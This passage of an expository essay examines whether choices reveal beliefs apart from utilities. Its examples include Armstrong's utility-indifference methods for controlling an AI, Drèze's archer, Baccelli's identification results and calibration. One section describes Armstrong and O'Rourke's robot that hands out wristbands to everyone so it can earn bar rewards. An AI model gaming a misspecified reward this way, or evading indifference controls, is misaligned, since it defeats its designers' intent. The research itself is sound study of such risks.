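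Before X, adding the constant and multiplying by zero lead to the same choices. But if X happens, an AI whose utilities after X are all zero is indifferent between all continuations, while an AI with the added constant still prefers some to others, because the same constant was added to all of them.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove a version of this for agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go, and call the effect "effective disbelief". Someone who is sure that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who is unsure will do the same if their reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet then doesn't change their reward. The theorem covers only events that the agent cannot influence, which they call "unriggable".

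### Can one change be safer than the other?

A reader of Armstrong's 2015 post asked why he considered false beliefs dangerous but altered utilities acceptable if both led to the same behaviour, and challenged him to name a case where the results would differ. Armstrong replied that he was thinking of factors at or near zero. An AI that concludes "I am in an impossible world" seemed to him more dangerous than one that concludes it is in a world it can't improve or worsen. He then admitted that his real reason was that the proposals he had heard for giving AIs false beliefs all seemed to fail, so changing the utility function felt safer. The reader thought the method at best disguised the problem.

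Armstrong then raised a more specific worry, that a designer who changes the probability of X must change many others to keep them consistent, whereas a change to the utility function needs no such repairs. Suppose X is a storm, with a probability of 0.5, and the AI thinks that a power cut has a probability of 0.8 if there is a storm and 0.4 if there isn't. Its overall probability for a power cut is then 0.6. If the designer raises the probability of a storm to 2/3 and changes nothing else, the AI's beliefs contradict each other, because they now imply that a power cut has a probability of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.667, while the AI still gives it 0.6.

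The reader's answer was to double the probability of every world in which X is true and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Storm and power cut | 0.4 | 0.533 |
| Storm, no power cut | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| Power cut, no storm | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The probability of a power cut rises to 0.667 without being adjusted separately, and the probability of a power cut given a storm is still 0.8. Doubling the odds of a storm gives the AI the beliefs that Bayes's rule would have produced from a forecast twice as probable with a storm coming as without one, although the AI received no such forecast. Armstrong had already said that changing the AI's starting probabilities might be equivalent to changing its utilities.

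I think the reader is right, as long as the factor is positive and X is beyond the AI's control. Later evidence doesn't help us tell the two designs apart, just as it didn't with the dollar and yen descriptions. Suppose each AI learns something that is four times as probable if X is false as if X is true. The AI with doubled odds lowers its probability for X from 2/3 to 1/3, and rates A at 3.33 and B at 6.67. The AI with doubled utilities lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/5, and rates them at 4 and 8, so both AIs switch to B.

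Armstrong had found, however, that changing the utility function and changing the beliefs differ at zero. If an AI gives X a probability of zero and then sees X happen, updating by Bayes's rule requires dividing by zero, and its beliefs no longer determine what it should do. An AI that instead has zero utility in the X-worlds still has accurate beliefs when X happens. That doesn't make it safe, because an AI that values all outcomes equally could do anything.

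His remark that false beliefs may not last is also somewhat persuasive for an AI that can examine where its beliefs came from. Such an AI might discover that it never received a forecast and discard the planted belief. Nothing it learned about the weather would show that a doubled utility was a mistake. But an AI able to rewrite itself could also change its utility function. Armstrong expected such an AI to keep its indifference to X unless it had some reason to drop it, but warned that this was not guaranteed.

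### An act that makes X more likely

The reader had claimed identical results only for beliefs unconnected with the AI's behaviour. That restriction matters a great deal. For example, the AI might also be able to choose an act C, which yields the same as B but raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.8.

| | Probability of X | Original AI | Utility in X-worlds doubled | 10 added to all utilities, then X-worlds doubled |
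|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Act B | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 23 |
| Act C | 0.8 | 4.8 | 8 | 26 |

The AI still picks A with doubled utilities. If the designer adds 10 to every utility before doubling, which by itself changes nothing, the AI picks C.

Adding 10 and then doubling gives the AI an extra 20 in the X-worlds and an extra 10 elsewhere, which is the same as 10 in every world plus a bonus of 10 if X happens. The bonus is worth 5 to an AI that takes A or B and 8 to one that takes C, and this difference of 3 is enough to overcome A's lead of 2. Adding any number above 6.67 would also have been enough. When the AI couldn't influence X, the bonus was worth the same under every act, so it didn't affect the AI's choice.

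If an AI can influence X, doubling its utility in the X-worlds is not equivalent to doubling the odds it assigns to X, and no choice of zero for the utility function fixes this. Suppose two acts both pay 4 whatever happens, and the second raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.8. An AI with false beliefs about X is indifferent between them, because it gets 4 either way. An AI with doubled utility gets 8 if X happens and 4 if it doesn't, so it prefers the act that promotes X, by 7.2 to 6. Subtracting 4 from every utility before doubling would remove this preference, but the AI would then prefer to promote X when both acts paid 8.

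The derivation fails at the step that leaves out Ω. Ω is 2P(X) + P(¬X), which is 1.5 for acts A and B but 1.8 for act C. Since Ω no longer divides every score by the same number, leaving it out can change the ranking.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that runs into this problem at a concert. At the door, it decides who gets a wristband marked "18 and over". It loses a point for asking someone for identification and a point for any mistake found by a human inspector, who checks 1 per cent of the crowd. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Half the crowd are adults, and looks correctly indicate whether someone is an adult for two-thirds of people. If only its work at the door counted, the robot would do best to go by looks. With the bar included, going by looks earns it about 0.50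 points per person, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. The designers wanted the robot to use wristbands to decide whom to serve, but inadvertently gave it a reason to hand them out.

One of their remedies makes the reward for drinks depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification, instead of whether the customer has one. The robot can't influence this, because it depends only on the customer's age. Another remedy, which uses effective disbelief, gives the robot a fixed reward unless the inspector checks, so the robot acts as if the inspector always will. Since inspectors correct wristbands, handing out extra ones no longer leads to extra sales and only risks a penalty.

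### Why a compensating constant needs the AI's probabilities

A designer who can't replace X with another event could try to make the AI indifferent to X by adding a constant to the utility of the X-worlds, so that their expected utility equals that of the ¬X-worlds. Armstrong points out that this requires access to the AI's own probabilities, whereas doubling does not.

In the example, B's utility of 4 in the X-worlds might be an average, such as a 40 per cent chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. To double it, the designer replaces 10 with 20 and leaves 0 alone, and doesn't need to know the probability. To find the compensating constant, the designer needs the average, and if the AI later revises the chance to 70 per cent, the average becomes 7 and the constant has to change. The constant also depends on what the AI will do. With utilities doubled, B yields 8 whether or not X happens, so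 it needs no constant. A yields 20 if X happens and 0 otherwise, so it needs a constant of −20.

Getting the balance right at the start is not enough. In another of Armstrong's examples, X is a coin landing heads, and someone the AI dislikes is about to bet on the coin. Suppose the AI loses 6 units of utility if this person wins, and thinks he is equally likely to bet on heads or tails. Heads and tails then both have an expected utility of −3, and the AI is indifferent. Once he bets on heads, heads is worth −6 and tails 0, so the AI has a reason to interfere with the coin. The designer therefore needs a separate constant for every history that could precede X, which is why Armstrong divided up the possible worlds by history in 2010.

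He thought people couldn't carry out this division and the AI would do it much better, but he saw a danger in leaving it to a system that was also revising its view of the world. The calculation can also fail if the AI becomes certain of the result before X is due, because one of the two averages then covers only worlds the AI considers impossible, and computing it means dividing zero by zero. He therefore preferred X to be a quantum measurement, whose result the AI can't learn in advance.

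The 2010 version of this method adjusts only the X-worlds, bringing their average utility into line with that of the ¬X-worlds after each act. A then scores 0, and B and C both score 8, whether or not the designer doubled anything first. The AI gains nothing by promoting X. But even when the method works, the AI chooses as if X could not happen, rather than as if the odds of X had doubled.

### What an archer's aim reveals

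Influence over X makes the zero point matter, which is a problem for Armstrong's designer but useful to an observer. The bettor's choices couldn't show whether a dollar was worth more to her in one state than in another, because she couldn't affect the exchange rate. If she could have, we could have promised her a fixed number of dollars and watched whether she pushed the rate up or down.

Jacques Drèze developed this idea in his 1958 doctoral thesis and a 1961 article. *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (Drèze, 1987) explains it with an archer who has a real chance of winning at the Olympics. The archer is indifferent between receiving $100 if he wins, if he loses or if a coin lands heads. He might not be indifferent if the prize were $100,000. He might aim to miss if losing paid that much, which is act-state dependence. Or winning might turn him from a contented sports teacher into a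 rich manufacturer of sports equipment who values money differently, which would make his utility state-dependent.

(Economists' term for the first possibility, moral hazard, comes from insurance. As Arrow observed, someone who has insured a house against fire for more than it is worth may become careless, or worse, and so change the probabilities on which the insurer relied.)

Drèze tests whether an agent can influence an event by checking whether he cares about timing. Suppose a coin decides whether the archer gets the $100,000 for winning the contest or for losing it, and he can bring his chance of winning anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. If the coin lands before the contest, he tries his best when the money goes with winning, which gives him a 0.5 chance of getting it, and aims wide when it goes with losing, which gives him a 0.9 chance. His average chance is 0.7. If the coin lands after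 the contest, his chance is 0.5 however he shoots, so he prefers it to land before. An archer with no influence over the result would have an average chance of 0.5 in both cases and wouldn't care about the timing.

Anscombe and Aumann's theorem includes an axiom that agents never care about the timing. Drèze replaces it with the weaker requirement that they never strictly prefer to find out later. He keeps their requirement that the agent rank lotteries the same way in every state that matters, and adds that an agent with a constant prize has no reason to influence the state. From these and the usual axioms he derives a set of probability functions, which we can call K, and a utility function u that doesn't vary with the state, such that the agent ranks each act f by

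V(f) = the maximum, over all p in K, of Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

The set K, which describes what the agent can bring about, is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. For the archer, the bet on winning has value 0.5 and the bet on losing has value 0.9, so an observer can infer that his chance of winning ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

The argument here depends heavily on the assumption about constant prizes, which is a claim about behaviour. An archer who wants to win for its own sake would still aim carefully if he were promised $100,000 whatever the result. Similarly, while Grant and Karni's envious advertising agent could only bet on demand, his choices did not reveal his pleasure in the client's failures. They would reveal it if he chose a poor campaign when his pay was the same either way.

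Drèze also sets aside two kinds of agent that his model doesn't fit. One dislikes the effort of influencing events, regardless of the results. The other is the nervous archer, whose aim gets worse as the stakes rise, so the prize affects what he is able to do.

### How much influence is enough

Baccelli gives a condition under which influence removes every rival description of the kind that reweighting produces. As before, p_f stands for the agent's probabilities under act f, and q_f for those that an observer proposes instead. Write m(s) for the ratio q_f(s)/p_f(s). Baccelli assumes that the rescaling of utility may depend on the state but not on the act, so m(s) has to be the same for every act. The new probabilities must add up to 1 under each act, which gives

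Σ p_f(s) · m(s) = 1 for every f

These equations have one unknown, m(s), for each state. Setting every m(s) to 1 always solves them and gives back the original description. This is the only solution if the agent's acts supply as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. Lists are linearly independent when none of them is a sum of multiples of the others.

Armstrong's AI makes a convenient test. With only A and B available, there is a single equation:

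0.5 · m(X) + 0.5 · m(¬X) = 1

The values 4/3 and 2/3 satisfy it. They turn the probability of X into 2/3, so an observer can describe an AI with doubled utilities as one with the original utilities and doubled odds. Act C adds a second equation:

0.8 · m(X) + 0.2 · m(¬X) = 1

With 4/3 and 2/3, the left-hand side is 1.2, so the supposed probabilities under C add up to more than 1. Only m(X) = m(¬X) = 1 satisfies both equations.

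The number of different lists of probabilities does not by itself determine whether a rival description fits. In Baccelli's first example, an agent facing three states has three lists, and a rival description still fits.

| | Agent's probabilities for states 1, 2 and 3 | Rival probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First list | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second list | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
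| Third list | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

Under every act, the rival description doubles the probability of state 1 and cuts the probability of state 3 by a third. It then halves utility in state 1 and multiplies it by 3/2 in state 3. This works because the agent's second list is the average of the other two, and state 3 is three times as likely as state 1 in all three lists. The agent can move probability between state 2 and the other states, but it can't make state 1 more likely relative to state 3, so its choices don't reveal how it compares those two.

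Even so, the observer has less freedom than before. Baccelli gives another set of rival lists, beginning with 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, 1/6, 1/3. The first would multiply utility in state 1 by 2/3 and the second by 1/4, which his assumption rules out.

His contrasting example keeps the first list of probabilities but changes the second to 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 and the third to 3/10, 1/10, 3/5. State 3 is three times as likely as state 1 under the first list, less than half as likely under the second and twice as likely under the third. The three lists are linearly independent, so there is no rival description.

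The proof also assumes that the agent has finitely many lists, that each list gives every state a positive probability, and that there is a best act and a worst act. Exerting influence must either carry no disutility for the agent or always carry the same amount. Baccelli admits that these conditions restrict behaviour, and claims only to have shown that identification is possible.

### When the act also changes utility

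The assumption that utility weights don't vary with the act is harder to defend on the basis of choices. Without it, the observer can reweight each act separately, and the original problem returns for each one. Baccelli thinks that weights that vary with the act have no clear interpretation, but insists on stating the assumption because other theorists had relied on it without saying so. It is weaker than assuming that utility never varies with the state, but the agent's choices still don't establish it.

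Act-dependent utility is easier to interpret when influence requires effort. A manager who works harder to raise profits changes their probabilities and also has a more tiring year. In his later paper, Baccelli shows how effort can hide influence completely. Consider two acts over three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| Act g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

Suppose an agent can't influence which state occurs, gives the three states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and has a utility equal to the money it gets. It values f the same as getting 25 for certain, and g the same as getting 8 for certain.

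Suppose an agent's probabilities and utilities both depend on the act. Under f, the probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and the utility of x is √x. The expected utility is (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, the utility of getting 25 for certain. Under g, the probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and the utility of x is log₂ x. The expected utility is 3, the utility of getting 8 for certain. This agent makes good results more likely but loses utility by doing so, and the two effects cancel out.

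Baccelli shows that the same construction works for every act, so the two agents can agree on all of them. The second agent believes that it has influence, yet it satisfies all of Savage's axioms. An observer can reweight its probabilities as freely as those of someone with no influence, so influence doesn't guarantee that the observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its choices.

### Act-dependent probabilities without influence

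Drèze held that choices reveal an agent's probabilities only if the agent can influence the states, and he and Aldo Rustichini repeated the claim in a survey decades later. Baccelli argues that the claim is wrong even for Drèze's own model. Drèze's condition requires probabilities that vary with the act, and an agent can have those without being able to influence the states.

Baccelli's main example is an agent with "maxmin expected utility", who considers several probability functions and values each act by whichever gives it the lowest expected utility. Suppose such an agent cannot affect X and thinks only that its probability lies between 0.4 and 0.7. She evaluates act A, which pays 10 if X happens and 0 otherwise, at a probability of 0.4, and gets 4. She evaluates act B, which pays 4 if X happens and 8 otherwise, at a probability of 0.7, and gets 5.2. The probabilities she uses for X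 and not-X are therefore (0.4, 0.6) for A and (0.7, 0.3) for B. There are two states and these two lists are linearly independent, so on Baccelli's assumptions no reweighted description fits her choices.

An optimist with the same range of probabilities would value each act using the probability that gives it the highest expected utility, which is 7 for A and 6.4 for B. Drèze's formula gives the same values for an agent who can actually set the probability of X anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, since that agent would raise it after choosing A and lower it after choosing B. The two agents make the same choices, so if Drèze's theorem identifies the probabilities of the agent who can influence X, it also identifies the optimist's.

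This solution isn't available to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, who applies one probability function to every act. If that agent also has no influence over the states, reweighting works as before. Choices can determine the range from 0.4 to 0.7, but Baccelli notes that the range may not measure belief alone, because it may reflect the agent's poor information about X or her dislike of uncertainty.

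## A founder who overrates her start-up and then learns something

The two rival descriptions of the bettor with dollars and yen still predicted the same bets after she heard news about the exchange rate. *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, a comment under the online post about the two billionaires, gives an example in which two such descriptions seem to predict different choices after new evidence.

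The commenter imagines a start-up with a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion, and would feel much more comfortable thinking of it as a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. Then some evidence arrives that is twice as probable if the start-up is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The true odds of success go from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18 per cent, and the expected profit rises to $1.636 billion. The comfortable odds go from 9:1 to 18:1. That is a probability of 18/19, or about 95 per cent, but an expected profit of only $0.947 billion. With success worth $1 billion, the founder would have to think it 164 per cent likely to arrive at the right figure. (Someone in the thread suggested 900 per cent as the upper limit, which is what certain success would require.)

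Another participant doubted that the two prospects were equal, since after about $10 million "the rest is just points on a scoreboard". That is a fair point about money, but reweighting works on utilities, so this example assumes that the founder's utility is her profit in billions of dollars.

### What the swap left out

To decide whether to invest, the founder has to compare her expected profit with what she has to put in. Suppose she must pay c billion dollars to invest, whether or not the company succeeds. She ends up with 9 − c if she invests and the company succeeds, −c if she invests and it fails, and 0 if she doesn't invest.

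Changing the probability of success from 0.1 to 0.9 requires multiplying the payoff by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 if the start-up succeeds and by 0.9/0.1 = 9 if it fails. The commenter divided the $9 billion by 9 but left the cost unchanged. A full reweighting divides the net payoff from success, 9 − c, by 9 and multiplies the loss of c from failure by 9.

| | Chance of success at first | Investing, if it succeeds | Investing, if it fails | Value before the evidence | Value after the evidence |
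|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original founder | 0.1 | 9 − c | −c | 0.9 − c | 1.636 − c |
| Swap as proposed | 0.9 | 1 − c | −c | 0.9 − c | 0.947 − c |
| Full reweighting | 0.9 | 1 − c/9 | −9c | 0.9 − c | 0.5789 × (1.636 − c) |

The last figure comes from

18/19 × (1 − c/9) + 1/19 × (−9c) = 11/19 × (18/11 − c)

which is the correct value times a positive number, so it is above zero for exactly the same costs. At a cost of $1.2 billion, the original founder stays out before the evidence and invests after it. So does the reweighted founder, for whom the value of investing goes from −0.3 to 0.25. With the swap as proposed, the founder stays out both times, because her figure only climbs to −0.25.

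The good news makes the cost matter less to the reweighted founder, so she doesn't need a probability of 164 per cent. She now gives probability 18/19 to the state where a dollar is worth only 1/9 to her, and 1/19 to the state where it is worth 9. On average, a dollar is now worth 18/19 × 1/9 + 1/19 × 9 = 0.5789 to her, down from 1 before the evidence. The incomplete swap seemed to work at first because, when that average is 1, a cost c that is the same in both states has an expected value of c whether or not it is rescaled.

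The full swap might not reassure the commenter much. The founder would think failure unlikely, but losing a dollar would hurt her 81 times as much if the start-up failed as if it succeeded.

### Updating a full reweighting

The same thing happens with any number of states. As before, the original agent has probabilities p and utilities U, and the reweighted agent has q and [p(s)/q(s)] · U(x, s). Write L(s) for the probability of the evidence in state s, and suppose both agents agree on it. Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of each state by L(s) and then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. That overall probability is P = Σ p(s)L(s) for the original agent and Q = Σ q(s)L(s) for the reweighted one. After the evidence, the reweighted agent values an act f at

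Σ [q(s)L(s)/Q] · [p(s)/q(s)] · U(f(s), s) = (1/Q) · Σ p(s)L(s) · U(f(s), s)

The original agent's new expected utility for f is the same sum divided by P instead of Q. The two values differ by the factor P/Q, which is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of acts stays the same. More evidence changes the factor but not the ranking. For the founder, L is in the ratio 2 to 1, so P/Q = (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)/(0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.1/1.9 = 0.5789.

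The proof assumes that the utility weights stay fixed while the agent learns. A large order from a customer might violate this, since it would be evidence of success but would also make the founder richer, and so might change what another dollar is worth to her. Nau works with "risk neutral probabilities", which are a person's betting rates for money and combine her beliefs with the value of money to her in each state. He finds that these rates obey Bayes's rule provided that, given the true state, she doesn't care about the evidence for its own sake and can't influence it. This result doesn't require identifying her true probabilities.

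A different problem arises when an agent's actions can change the probabilities of the states. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, derives the same kind of factor for such agents and shows that it may differ between actions. If it does, news can reveal that a reweighting is wrong even though it had fitted until then.

Suppose, for example, that a patient has a 0.2 chance of a heart attack. A drug would lower this to 0.1 if he has a certain gene and raise it to 0.3 if he doesn't, and he thinks the two equally likely. Until he takes a genetic test, the drug would leave his chance at 0.2, so an observer can reweight his beliefs and utilities as though he had no influence over whether he has an attack. The observer might describe him as believing the chance is 0.5, and multiply his utility by 0.4 if he has an attack and by 1.6 if he doesn't. Suppose also that insurance would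 give him a utility of 10 in both cases, and that the drug costs him nothing.

Now the test finds the gene. The patient still doesn't care whether he takes the drug, because he gets 10 either way. The reweighted patient gets 4 after an attack and 16 without one. The drug would cut his chance of an attack from 0.5 to 0.31, so he values taking it at 12.3 and not taking it at 10.

Karni reports that this can matter in insurance with moral hazard. An insurer may describe a client's present preferences correctly but use the wrong probabilities and utilities to do so. When new information calls for a new policy, the insurer may then offer one that the client will accept but that no longer gives him a reason to take the care the insurer is counting on.

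### Two bettors and ten tails

The reweighted founder and the original founder learn the same things from the same evidence, so they keep betting alike. But two people who bet alike at first and interpret the evidence differently will start to bet differently once they see it.

Anna knows that a coin is fair, but a dollar won on heads is worth twice as much to her as a dollar won on tails. Ben values all dollars alike and is unsure how the coin is weighted. His opinion about its chance of heads, h, is a Beta(2,1) distribution, which has density 2h and so favours high values. He would hold this opinion if he had started by thinking every value of h equally likely and then seen one toss land heads. The distribution's mean, 2/3, is his probability for heads on the next toss.

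Both bettors are indifferent between $1 on heads and $2 on tails. Anna values a dollar twice as much if the coin lands heads, while Ben thinks heads is twice as likely as tails. The coin then lands tails ten times in a row. Ben's probability for heads after n tails is 2/(3 + n), but Anna learns nothing about the next toss because she already knows the coin is fair.

| Tails seen | Ben's probability for heads | Prize on tails that Ben likes as much as $1 on heads | The same for Anna |
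|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | $0.33 | $2.00 |
| 10 | 2/13 ≈ 0.154 | $0.18 | $2.00 |

We could also tell them apart after a less unusual run. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Ben's probability is 52/103, or about 0.505, and he bets at almost even odds, while Anna still wants $2.

Anna and Ben matched only on a single toss, so this doesn't contradict the proof. With several tosses, a state is a whole sequence of heads and tails. For two tosses, Anna gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4, while Ben gives 1/2 to two heads and 1/6 to each of the others. To bet like Ben on the second toss, Anna would have to value a dollar won on heads three times as much as a dollar won on tails if the first toss landed heads, and equally if it landed tails. After ten tails, she would have to value a dollar won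 on heads only 2/11 as much. Her values would therefore have to depend on the whole sequence, including tosses on which she had no money.

We could instead make Ben certain that h is 2/3. Then no run of tails will change his mind, and he will go on betting like Anna for as long as they play. The same is true if he thinks someone is faking the tosses he sees.

Checking whether a person's bets respond to evidence is therefore a useful but inconclusive test of whether belief lies behind them. It relies on the assumption that information changes an agent's beliefs but not its tastes, which Karni counts among the basic ideas of Bayesian theory. The observer must also know roughly what an agent should learn from the evidence. A commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out that any posterior belief is consistent with any evidence, given a convoluted enough prior. When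 Anna's odds don't change, the observer can rule out that she has an open mind about the coin, but her bets could still reflect a fixed belief. When Ben's odds change, the observer could still attribute this to a change of taste, but would have to explain why his taste for heads happened to follow Bayes's rule.

Some economists apply the test to real decisions. An employer who hires few people from some group may dislike the group or may believe that its members are less productive. *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* explains that extra information about each applicant can change the belief but not the dislike, so it should affect hiring differently in the two cases. For loans, researchers could compare approval rates before and after a bank introduces automated credit scoring.

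Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that a researcher can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under each of two information sources, if one source is strictly more informative than the other. One source is enough if the researcher already knows how its signals relate to the states. *Belief identification by proxy* objects that the method needs many independent choices. The method suits a bank with thousands of applicants better than a founder with one start-up.

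### Calibration and honest answers

The comment about the founder gives another reason to avoid wrong probabilities, which has more to do with learning than with logic. Good decisions are easier to reach when probabilities match frequencies, because the best known way to learn the right combination of probability and utility is to get each right separately.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, of all the events to which she gives a 90 per cent chance, about 90 per cent happen. If the founder gives every venture like hers a 90 per cent chance and one in ten succeeds, she is badly calibrated, whatever weights she puts on success and failure.

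An observer could easily choose between the two descriptions by assuming that the founder was calibrated, but that assumption rules out the false beliefs the observer is testing for. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, addresses the same problem for doctors, judges and managers. It is hard to show that these people make systematic mistakes because researchers don't know their preferences or what information they had. A judge who detains many defendants who would have returned for trial may be overestimating the risk of flight, or may mind a missed court date more than the researcher supposes.

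An observer can learn more from an agent's calibration when the agent has a long record of similar bets, because someone open to evidence should gradually move their probabilities towards the observed frequencies, as Ben does.

The observer could also ask Anna how likely heads is. If she is honest, she will say that it has an even chance, which distinguishes her from Ben before the first toss. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a case in which asking someone would work much better than watching her bets. A local expert believes that a certain candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff she collected afterwards would matter to her. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who relied on her bets would misread her forecast.

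Economists nevertheless tend to prefer bets to statements, partly because they want the beliefs on which a person is ready to act. But it can be hard to check one against the other. Suppose the founder says that her company has a 90 per cent chance of success and then refuses to bet on it at even money. She may be deceiving herself, but the fully reweighted founder would also refuse, because she values a one-dollar bet at 0.9 × 1/9 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.8.

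### A scored forecast is a bet

Paying people for accurate forecasts seems to give them a reason to be honest. Under a *quadratic scoring rule*, someone who reports a probability r for heads might receive 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the coin lands heads and 1 − r² dollars if it lands tails. If she values every extra dollar equally, she does best by reporting her actual probability.

But as *Dual Scoring* puts it, such a rule amounts to a menu with one bet for each possible report, so choosing a report means choosing a bet whose payoff depends on the state.

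| Report | Paid on heads | Paid on tails | Worth to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $0.75 | $0.75 | 1.125 |
| 2/3 | $0.89 | $0.56 | 1.167 |

Anna values a dollar twice as much if the coin lands heads, so she does better by reporting 2/3, although she knows the coin is fair. Ben would report 2/3 because he believes it. In general, if a dollar is worth w₁ in one state and w₂ in the other, a person reports her true odds multiplied by w₁/w₂. *Belief identification by proxy* derives this for the quadratic rule and notes that almost all standard methods have the same weakness. Some of them pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the effect of risk aversion, but the prize can still be worth more in one state than in another.

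Financial stakes can also distort a forecast. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that an expert's other interests in an event can affect the probabilities elicited by scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes. Suppose a founder thinks success and failure equally likely, would be ten times as rich after success, and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to her wealth. If we score her forecast with small sums of money, she will report odds of 1:10 for success, or a probability of about 9 per cent. Like the envious advertising agent, she would look more pessimistic than she is.

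*Belief identification by proxy* proposes a way to score forecasts that avoids these stakes. In its version of the husband-and-wife case, the husband is paralysed, and his wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this would mean that she gave him a 0.9 chance of recovery. A quadratic score would also lead her to report 0.9. Now suppose he enters a trial in which half the patients receive a promising drug and half a placebo. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't, instead of asking whether he will recover. She is paid for each answer only if its condition comes true, so his health is the same whenever she is paid for that answer. A dollar is then worth the same to her whichever treatment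 he got, and she has no reason to distort the answer.

Say she answers 0.8 and 0.4. Her overall probability of recovery, r, must then satisfy

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. The chance that he recovers on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the chance that he is on the placebo at all is 0.5, so she gives him a 0.1 chance of recovery without the drug. That was her belief before the trial. The insurance policy then shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

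The method also makes assumptions. The wife must not care which treatment her husband had once she knows how he is, so the drug can't have side effects that worry her. She must think that the placebo doesn't change his chances, and she must accept that half the patients get the drug. Her choices can't confirm these assumptions, which are still easier to believe than the assumption that she doesn't care whether he recovers. The known frequency of one half rules out the rival description. To reconcile the figure of 0.9 with her two answers, an observer would have to claim that she thinks he is 79 per cent likely to have received the drug, when she knows that the chance is 50 per cent.

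## A cautious investor described as a pessimist who cares only about money

The reweighted founder agreed with the original about investments of any size, because an extra dollar was worth the same to her however many she already had. For most people, the value of an extra dollar depends on how many they already have. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes Bart, an investor who buys bonds instead of stocks. He might be investing his retirement fund, so that losing money would hurt him badly, or he might overestimate the risk of stocks because he grew up during a financial crash. Suppose an observer prefers the second explanation and adds that Bart cares only about how much money he can expect to make. This fixes the new objective, so the observer can adjust only the beliefs attributed to Bart.

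Someone is *risk-averse* if they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, this happens when *marginal utility*, the extra utility from one more dollar, falls as wealth rises. With a logarithmic utility function, u(w) = ln w, marginal utility is 1/w, so doubling someone's wealth halves the utility they get from an extra dollar. A risk-neutral agent ranks gambles only by their average payoff.

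### Small bets and large ones

An investor with logarithmic utility will have $200 in a boom and $50 in a bust, and thinks them equally likely. An extra dollar is worth 1/200 = 0.005 to her in a boom and 1/50 = 0.02 in a bust. If a small bet pays x(s) in state s, where her wealth is w(s), it changes her expected utility by approximately

Σ p(s) · u′(w(s)) · x(s)

where u′ is marginal utility. Dividing by the sum of p(s) · u′(w(s)) over all states turns this into an average of the payoffs, with weights

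q(s) = p(s) · u′(w(s)) / Σ p(t) · u′(w(t))

The weights add up to 1. Economists call them *risk-neutral probabilities*, because a risk-neutral agent who believed them would make the same small bets. For the investor, q(boom) is 0.5 × 0.005 / (0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.2. On small bets, she therefore behaves like a pessimist who gives the boom a probability of 0.2 and wants only to maximise expected money.

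Both states are equally likely and her utility is logarithmic, so she accepts a bet exactly when it raises the product of her wealth in the two states above 200 × 50 = 10,000.

| Bet | Pessimist's expected gain | Product of the investor's wealths | Pessimist | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $1 in a bust, lose $3.90 in a boom | $0.02 | 10,001.1 | accepts | accepts |
| Win $2 in a bust, lose $7.80 in a boom | $0.04 | 9,994.4 | accepts | rejects |
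| Win $40 in a bust, lose $150 in a boom | $2.00 | 4,500 | accepts | rejects |

The approximation ignores the change in marginal utility as the bet makes her richer or poorer. For the $1 bet, it predicts a gain of 0.00025 in expected utility, but the change in marginal utility reduces this by about 0.0002. Doubling the bet doubles the predicted gain but roughly quadruples the reduction. The $40 bet has slightly better odds, since she risks $3.75 for each dollar she might win, but she would want to stop well before a bet that size, which would leave her with $50 in a boom and $90 in a bust.

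Choosing a different probability for the pessimist doesn't help. A money-maximiser accepts the $1 bet only if the probability of a boom is below 1/4.9, or 0.204, and rejects the $40 bet only if it is above 40/190, or 0.211. No belief about the economy fits both of her choices. As the theorem about the bettor implies, reweighting would have to leave her utility logarithmic within each state. (The next case involves a joint change of probabilities and desirabilities that resembles this one but isn't confined to small stakes.)

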